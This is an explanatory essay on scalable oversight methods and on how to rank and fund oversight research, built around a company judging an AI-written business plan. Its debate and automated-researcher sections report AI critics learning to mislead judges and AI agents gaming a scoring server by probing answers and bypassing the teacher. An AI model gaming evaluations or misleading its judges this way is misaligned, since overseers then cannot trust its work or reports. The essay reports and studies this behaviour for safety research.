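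*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment with claims about COVID-19, in which people were more accurate overall after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. Among those who started out sceptical of mainstream views, accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after hearing one adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate may only help judges who already know enough to follow it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested AI judges and found that debate beat a single adviser when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges and found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

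### Debate as a training method

Developers can also use debate to train a model, with an AI as the judge because people can't judge attempts quickly enough. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the model was fooling the judge.

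Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the model also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Two points is a small gain. The steadiness matters more, because a developer without the correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and wouldn't know when to stop.

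Here debate made it harder for the solution writer to mislead the judge, but the critic learned to mislead the judge too. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how the critic filled its critiques with bold type and capital letters and called every flaw catastrophic and irrefutable. With no limit on length, the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, which may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake.

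*Research update* describes a similar experiment with other models, in which critics agreed with a solution at first and then attacked it in their last turn, when the author could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the solutions still improved. Extra rounds may offer some protection, since they made judges harder to game in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. Strengthening the critic as well as the author made little difference there.

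Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to write the rules of the debates, audit the results and revise the rules. That would take far less time than judging every answer. But people who audit strategic plans must still be able to recognise a bad plan.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debate can fail even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong, because the dishonest debater can break it into so many difficult steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

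Suppose the boiler company's plan uses 100 steps to show that heat pumps will be profitable by year six. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither AI can tell which. If the critic challenges a step at random, it will pick a sound one 99 times out of 100. The author can then defend that step, and the directors will accept a false conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose giving the critic a different job. The author breaks the argument into steps as before, but the critic now estimates how likely each step is to be true. To win, the author has to show that one of those estimates is too high or too low. In this example, the critic can give every step 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument holds with probability

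$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

so the directors shouldn't rely on it. The author can't show that any particular estimate is wrong without knowing where the flaw is.

The method can also reject sound arguments. If all 100 steps are true and the critic still gives each one 99%, each estimate is off by too little for the author to exploit, and the conclusion again gets 37%. An honest author needs a "stable" argument, one where slight changes in the probabilities of the steps don't much change the probability of the conclusion. Several separate lines of evidence for the profit forecast would be more stable than one long chain. If the author can't find a stable argument, the method rejects the claim, which is safe but unhelpful when the claim is true.

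UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats a solution to this problem as one of several conditions for relying on debate, along with good human input. The proposed solution is still new, and the July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper corrects an error in the main theorem. Guan and Hou tried the method with AI agents in *When Debate Fails*, but on long reading tasks with checkable answers, which are very different from a strategic plan.

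### Adding up correlated evidence

Checking every part correctly isn't enough if the parts depend on each other. Suppose the boiler company would launch five products, each with an 80% chance of success, and would survive if at least two succeeded. If the products are independent, the chance that fewer than two succeed is

$$0.2^5 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^4 \approx 0.7\%$$

If all five need cheap electricity and succeed or fail together, the chance is 20%. The 80% figure is correct for each product in both cases, so five teams that each checked one product would find nothing wrong.

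Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing forms of decomposition and debate do not satisfactorily solve this problem. Most assume that the parts are easy to combine. Debate, for instance, treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. But a safety assessment, like a business plan, combines many probabilities that may depend on each other in complicated ways.

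The objection is weaker when somebody has noticed the connection. A critic could tell the directors that all five products need cheap electricity, and they would understand at once. But the critic would be less likely to notice a habit it shared with the AI that wrote the forecasts, such as underestimating delays.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much of the original information the new studies had preserved. People would also be less likely to miss connections between studies, because there would be fewer of them. This is still only a proposal.

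### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, assumes that the supervisor knows less than the model. A weak supervisor judges many examples, and a stronger model trains on those judgements. The hope is that the strong model already understands the task better than the supervisor and only has to learn what the supervisor wants, so it can ignore mistakes that follow no pattern. But if the supervisor always makes the same kind of mistake, the strong model may learn that too.

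Researchers usually test this with a small model as the teacher and measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

Here $W$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $S$ is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $C$ is the student's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents tried to improve the method. The teacher and the student were both small models that judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

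The agents could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server, so they may have partly fitted their methods to the test questions. Their best method recovered less on two tasks held back for a fairer test, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the small models, so the best method may still be untested at production scale.

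The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and stopped using the teacher. Others worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified these entries and concluded that people must inspect the methods as well as the scores. For now, Wen and colleagues can understand the agents' ideas and check them far faster than they could come up with them. They expect some future ideas to be much harder to verify.

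The boiler company's directors could try the same approach by comparing many pairs of old plans and training a strong model on their choices. If the directors' mistakes are scattered, the model may become a better judge than they are. If they always prefer plans that promise fast growth, the model will probably learn to prefer them too. The model may have more expertise than the directors, but it gives them no new way to check any of the 200 pages, and they can't calculate its PGR on ten-year plans without knowing which plans were good.

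### Carrying good conduct over to harder tasks

When nobody can score the task that matters, developers can train a model on a similar task that they can score and hope that its good behavior carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that must design experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. The developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The boiler company's AI could similarly learn to forecast next quarter's sales and say how sure it is, and the directors would hope that it took the same care over year ten.

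Researchers have some evidence of carry-over between tasks they can score. In Wen and colleagues' coding test, the student trained on easy and medium problems, but some test problems were harder. The PGR of 0.47 covers all the test problems, so it is only a rough measure of how much carried over.

Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures bears more directly on good conduct. Anthropic reports that Claude's fixes closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 could see benchmark scores as it worked, so it did not rely on its own judgement alone. Anthropic did not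 test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

All these tests measured conduct that somebody already knew how to score. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well conduct carries over to a task that can't be scored. They also reject the common argument for optimism that models write well even though no program can grade writing. People can judge writing, so developers may have trained models directly on good writing.

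Pfau suggests that carry-over may get less reliable. Models now have many human examples that link checkable work to good judgement, such as proofs with clear explanations. As models surpass human abilities, they will have fewer such examples, and training will depend more on what people happen to prefer.

Bad conduct might also carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a coding model rewarded for tampering with its tests could learn to act as though the ends justify the means. Better checking on easy tasks could therefore make a model safer on hard ones, even if nobody can check those.

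One way to learn more is to use hard questions whose answers have since become known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff. The boiler company's first-year sales would be a start, though only weak evidence about year ten.

### Judging the process

A director who can't tell whether a forecast is right may still be able to find out how the AI arrived at it. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence matters more as the output gets harder to judge. Researchers can study how a model's behaviour changes across settings, or examine its internal activity. He also mentions training an AI to imitate a trusted expert so closely that people could rely on it where they can't check its work, though he is very uncertain whether this would work.

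One of the agents' methods in Wen and colleagues' experiment used the strong model's internal activity. It presented each pair of answers in both orders and looked for an internal pattern that flipped when the order did. Finding the pattern required no labels, but the pattern didn't show which state meant that the first answer was better, so the method used the interpretation that agreed with the weak teacher more often. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the pattern and the teacher agreed, and recovered 0.93 of the gap.

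This suggests that a model's internal activity can contain information about quality that its supervisor lacks. But the models were small, and researchers could check the result against known answers. A different tool did little better than guessing in the 2024 study of models that had learned to mislead people, so success on one kind of model may not extend to another.

Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts from the agents that worked on the ten alignment failures, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Nobody knows how many attempts it missed, but Anthropic thinks it caught most of them because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their reasoning. Anthropic warns that future models may not.

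For the last 30 pages of the plan, a monitor might discover that the AI had dropped a scenario with expensive electricity because the chief executive disliked it. An internal probe might suggest that the AI doubted its own forecast for year ten. Either finding would help the directors avoid being misled. If the monitor and the probe found nothing, the directors would have some reason to think the forecast was sincere, but a sincere forecast can be wrong. To learn how often the AI's sincere long-run forecasts come true, the directors would need to compare them with actual outcomes, which they don't have.

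### What is left of the plan

With enough help, the directors could check most of the factual pages and settle many of the technical disputes. They still wouldn't know whether heat pumps would be profitable in year ten, or whether the plan ignored something that no AI or person had thought of. They would also miss the combined risk of the five products unless somebody noticed what the products had in common.

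The company could reduce the damage from a mistake by keeping the boiler factory open until year seven instead of year four. Running both businesses for longer would cost money, but the directors would see three more years of heat pump sales before closing the factory. Those sales would give them some of the evidence that no oversight method can supply now.

In the table, "untested" marks a pairing that none of the studies above measured.

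| Method | Time | Expertise | Evidence of outcomes | Resistance to being misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Helped on long texts (+25 points) | Helped on exam questions (+18 points, but very few questions) | Untested | No gain in detecting deception |
| Debate | Untested | Corrected some people's false beliefs (41.3% to 57.6%) | Untested | Helped an AI judge during training, but critics learned to mislead it |
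| Weak-to-strong training | Untested | Worked on small models (PGR up to 0.97); no clear gain on a production model; untested with human teachers | Untested | Untested |
| Training on easy-to-check tasks | Untested | Some carry-over to harder coding problems (PGR 0.47, easier problems included) | Fixes carried over to new tests; untested where nobody can score the task | Reduced deception on benchmarks; effect on human evaluators untested |
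| Judging the process | An AI monitor read about 1,600 transcripts; time saved untested | Internal signals helped small models (PGR 0.93) | Untested against long-run results | Found cheating in 39 transcripts; number missed unknown |

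## Which oversight research is urgent under each forecast

A charity that can pay for only one research programme on oversight may do better to choose a limit that binds three years from now than the one that binds first. The later limit may deserve the money more if the research is slow, nobody else will fund it, and evaluators wouldn't notice when they began to fail. Funding work on the first limit could be a mistake if a few months of work would relieve it, or if companies are already paying for that work.

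### Time left and time needed

Slack combines two of these considerations. If a limit will bind in $L$ years and the research to relieve it takes $R$ years, then

$$\text{slack} = L - R$$

Charlie Griffin similarly argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment research has to solve the alignment problem for each level of capability before AI reaches that level. It doesn't have to advance at the same speed as capabilities research.

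In an example with invented numbers, reviewers of AI-written code are already short of time, and a programme to speed up their work needs six months. The limit on judging strategic advice binds in three years, and a programme to relieve it needs four. Even if both programmes start today, the shortfall will last six months for code review and a year for strategic advice, so their slack is minus six months and minus one year. By this measure, the advice programme is more urgent, although its limit binds much later.

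Only half a year separates the two, so modest changes can reverse the ranking.

| Change in the assumptions | Slack, code review (years) | Slack, strategic advice (years) | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −1.0 | Advice |
| Advice limit binds in four years | −0.5 | 0 | Code |
| Code review research takes 18 months | −1.5 | −1.0 | Code |
| AI halves the research time for both | −0.25 | +1.0 | Code |
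| AI halves the research time for code review only | −0.25 | −1.0 | Advice |
| AI halves both research times, and the advice limit binds in 18 months | −0.25 | −0.5 | Advice |
| Advice limit already binds | −0.5 | −4.0 | Advice |

Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily change the order of urgency. If AI speeds up the research and brings the limits closer by the same factor, both shortages shrink by that factor and the order stays the same. The order changes if AI speeds up one kind of research more than the other, or speeds up research without bringing the advice limit closer.

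Nobody knows when the advice limit will bind, which makes an early start more valuable. Suppose it is equally likely to bind in one, three or five years, so that the research would finish three years late, one year late or one year early. The average slack is still minus one year, but the average shortage is 1.3 years, because finishing early in one case doesn't shorten the shortage in the others.

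The charity should also ask what would happen without its money. If software firms would start the code review research within a month anyway, funding it shortens the code shortage by a month. If nobody would start the advice research for two years, funding it shortens the advice shortage by two years. If the programmes cost the same, the charity should prefer code only if a month of the code shortage does 24 times as much harm as a month of the advice shortage. That seems unlikely for ordinary software, because an outage is hard to miss, while a company may not discover that it misjudged a strategy until it has spent the money.

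### If review time runs out first

Catalini and colleagues advise companies to invest heavily in checking AI's work, because trusted results will give them an advantage over competitors. But they think companies have strong incentives to skimp on it, since human checking is expensive and other people bear part of the harm from mistakes. They also expect companies to keep their most useful records, such as those of rare failures and near misses, to themselves, so others will repeat the same errors. They therefore want governments to pay for public registries of outcomes, common formats for audits and incident reports, and independent testers who publish what they find.

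Their model shows why records matter. In slightly simplified form, the cost of checking a task is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S\,\chi}$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ is the wait for feedback, $S$ is the expert's skill, and $\chi$ grows with the stock of past cases. If a registry doubles $\chi$, the cost halves, although nobody has become more skilled and feedback arrives no sooner. This is plausible for payment fraud, where a new case often resembles thousands of old ones. It is much less plausible for a merger between two particular companies.

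Catalini and colleagues would also make firms pay for more of the damage they cause. Suppose a firm saves $1 million a year by skipping checks, which creates a 1% yearly chance of $300 million in damage. If the firm is liable for only $20 million of that, its expected cost is $200,000 a year, and skipping the checks is profitable. If it is liable for all of it, its expected cost is $3 million a year, and checking is cheaper. Catalini and colleagues propose mandatory insurance or capital reserves for the more autonomous commercial agents. But insurers can't set a price without good incident data, and they may be unable to cover the wider effects of the most capable systems at any price.

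Training is the part of this agenda that is easiest to start too late. Catalini and colleagues want public money for "flight simulators for work", in which junior staff practise the judgements they no longer learn from routine tasks. Producing an experienced reviewer takes more than a year, whereas a company can buy a review tool in a week. So even if evaluators' time is the first limit, research on faster review may be less urgent than research on how to train new reviewers.

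### If expertise runs out first

Carlsmith recommends that developers first automate empirical safety research, because people can check much of it by experiment. Developers should then use the automated researchers to test and improve ways of evaluating conceptual work. These automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, models' internal activity, and how models behave outside the situations they were trained in.

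The plan builds on what Jan Leike in 2022 called a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Carlsmith uses the term for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks such an AI would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and he is cautiously optimistic that building it requires no major advance that people can't test.

In Leike's version, automated researchers work on oversight itself. Copies of Claude made an early attempt at this when they worked on weak-to-strong training at Anthropic, though the human researchers could score every idea because they had the correct answers.

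Whether to automate first depends on how much of the work people can measure. Suppose the four-year advice programme could begin with a year spent building automated researchers, who would then do the measurable part three times as fast. If $m$ is the measurable share, the programme takes

$$R = 1 + \frac{4m}{3} + 4(1-m)$$

years. If everything is measurable, it takes 2.3 years instead of 4, and the slack becomes positive. If half is, it takes 3.7 years. If only a quarter is, it takes 4.3 years, which is longer than doing the work without automation. The detour saves time only when $m$ is above three-eighths, unless people get on with the rest of the work in the meantime.

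The measurable share may be smaller than it looks. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical research from conceptual research and from direct work to make a particular system more aligned. Cotton-Barratt considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current AI. But he counts designing benchmarks and metrics, often the hardest part of today's empirical work, as conceptual. Carlsmith's automated researchers could compare a hundred ways of judging strategic advice, but someone would first have to decide what counts as judging it well.

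In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that agents working on ten alignment failures produced best methods that outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours, which is not long to develop a new method. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for many of them, and they contrast these failures with scalable oversight, which they describe as hard to supervise.

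### If outcomes are missing

Bowkis and colleagues give priority to predicting how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and to better supervision of fuzzy tasks. They also want ways to measure how well AI does such tasks, and they propose several experiments that could start now:

- Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first half of a finished research project, then compare how it continues with what people did.
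- They could test whether agents correctly forecast groups of connected events. Three neighbouring countries might each have a 10% chance of rationing gas next winter, but the chance that all three do is far above 0.1% if one cold spell would affect them all.
- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, while another team tries to find them with AI help. The result would be a catalogue of errors that escape each kind of review.
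- Non-experts could work with agents on research problems that specialists have already solved, in differently organised teams, to see which arrangement reproduces the right answers most often.

Each experiment is feasible because it has a known answer, but a method that works on finished projects may fail on a question nobody has answered.

Some of this research has to wait for outcomes, and neither money nor AI can shorten the wait. If a company adopts an AI-written five-year plan in 2026, the full results will arrive in 2031. Researchers can analyse those results later, but they can't go back and record what evaluators thought of the plan before the outcome was known. If missing outcomes are the first limit, collecting those judgements now may be more urgent than developing any new oversight method.

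### If evaluators are misled first

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks too few people are working to make AI good at conceptual tasks that are very hard to check. The models he used seemed to do only cursory work on such tasks. He expects that researchers will need to build tests for these tasks, which will be difficult, and then train models to do well on them.

Greenblatt advises safety researchers to be selective. If they fix the overselling that programmers already complain about, they may only do what a company would have done a few months later. They may also help AI companies sell more, which he considers harmful because he thinks it speeds up AI progress. For these ordinary problems, he would rather give companies a reason to shift some of their own effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy.

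Greenblatt's advice applies the same test as the charity, which asks what would happen without its money. The advice depends on companies noticing the problem, and he admits that they may handle it badly even by commercial standards. If they did, safety researchers would have to choose between improving a product they would rather not improve and leaving a dangerous fault in place.

### A shared need and a dispute about order

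Carlsmith, Greenblatt, and Bowkis et al. all expect AI to do well on easy-to-check work before it can be trusted with the rest. They also doubt that training on people's direct approval will be enough for the hardest tasks. Catalini et al. add that using one AI to check another can create false confidence when the two share blind spots.

Most of these agendas need a supply of tasks that are hard for the evaluator but have answers somebody else knows. Bowkis and colleagues would take them from completed research. The registries that Catalini and colleagues propose could supply others from business and medicine, and Greenblatt's tests would probably draw on similar material. A funder who doesn't know which limit will bind first could reasonably start by funding such tasks, because they would help to test oversight under any of the forecasts.

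They differ more on what to do first. Carlsmith would begin with measurable research, while Greenblatt would leave much of the easier work to companies. The two approaches are compatible if AI agents do the measurable research and people do the rest. Bowkis and colleagues raise the more serious objection that once agents begin to design the metrics as well as optimise for them, a hidden flaw in one metric will spread to all the research that relies on it. Carlsmith's plan would then produce results faster without making them more trustworthy.

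### Whether companies will solve it anyway

Companies are working on the limits that bind early, because they can see these problems and gain commercially from fixing them. Meta built a system to approve low-risk code because its reviewers had fallen behind, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied moved labour from coding to review. Anthropic's newer models write far fewer dishonest summaries of coding sessions.

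Whether the solutions will help with later limits depends on what companies build. Greenblatt considers two possibilities besides better grading and training that carries over to hard tasks. Companies might make AI extremely good at raising easily measured scores and find that this is enough to speed up their own research, which would not help with safety work that is hard to check. Or they might develop oversight methods for tasks on which people mostly agree, which would help with parts of safety research but would not come close to making it safe to hand the whole field to AI. He concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch".

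Carlsmith finds somewhat more comfort in them, because companies also need better evaluation if AI is to design products, plan strategies and find cancer treatments. If companies learn to judge biology research that no expert could judge unaided, the same methods may work for alignment research. But he notes that mistakes in other fields may matter less, so a method could be good enough to sell and still too unreliable for a safety assessment. He adds that companies may automate AI research well before biology, in which case the help would come too late. In terms of slack, methods from other fields reduce $R$ only if they arrive before the limit binds.

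Formal verification is one tool that has already carried over. In *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) describes how the nonprofit Resolution used AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry. A researcher and the agents wrote a 112-page plan, then an AI coordinator assigned the steps to other agents. The work took about a week, produced some 600,000 lines of Lean and cost an estimated $135,000 in AI usage. Resolution wants to use the theorem to study how the geometry of a model's training relates to generalisation (how the model behaves in situations it did not train on).

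This is good evidence that tools for checking proofs can speed up safety research, including research on a limit that companies have less reason to study. But the proof checker can only confirm the mathematics. Researchers still have to find out whether the theory describes real models, and then judge whether it justifies trusting a model more capable than any they have tested.

### Where the money goes in 2026

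Some of the largest new funding is for problems that companies may neglect. Resolution, formerly called Sequent, argues that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to give people confidence in a superintelligent AI before someone trains it. It is therefore working on several lines of theory and experiment, any of which could fail, and investing heavily in automation. It believes better theory will allow more automation, because theory helps decide which directions are worth pursuing.

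According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving has committed $108 million, with another $52 million conditional on hiring and the need for computing power. At $135,000 each, the full grant would pay for nearly 1,200 projects like the formalised theorem, so money for AI usage is unlikely to be Resolution's main constraint. Finding people who can choose the right theorems may be harder, which is one reason a bigger budget may not speed up the research much.

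Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, which Stan (2026) describes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving calls for people to start new AI safety initiatives and asks for work on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", a criterion close to the test of what would happen without the money.

The British government's AI Security Institute has a similar priority. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, covers the question of how training shapes generalisation. This matches one of the two priorities of Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the institute. Carlsmith's plan and Resolution's both depend on the same question.

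Companies' published priorities are more mixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The grants cover making such models safer to release, understanding alignment failures, and measuring and forecasting risk. One suggested project would train a model to get better at defending computer systems without getting much better at attacking them. This work is useful, but it would do little to help an evaluator who can't judge a model's advice.

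Information about the larger laboratories is older. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed Google DeepMind teams for automated alignment research and for "amplified oversight", another name for scalable oversight. In the same review, Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI and no named successor to Superalignment, the company's former team for controlling AI much smarter than people. But OpenAI had a team for safety oversight and was forming another to study misalignment, and a company can do such research without publishing an agenda.

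All these programmes focus on the safety of AI itself. They may produce better ways to judge a company's five-year plan or a government's economic policy, but only as a by-product. If evaluation fails first on strategic advice, the people who rely on that advice will probably have to fund much of the research into evaluating it, and they may not know they need that research.

Funding for the slower research also depends on how well the AI industry does financially. Stan reported in September that the next wave of donations was on hold until AI companies listed their shares, and Anthropic has since done so. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, but said they would have guessed higher.

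Such a crash could interrupt a four-year programme halfway through. Another comment suggests that this might not matter much, because the money would be less necessary if AI progress also slowed. Suppose a crash added a year to the research in the strategic advice example. If it also delayed the limit by two years, the slack would improve from minus one year to zero. If it delayed the limit by only six months, the slack would worsen to minus a year and a half.
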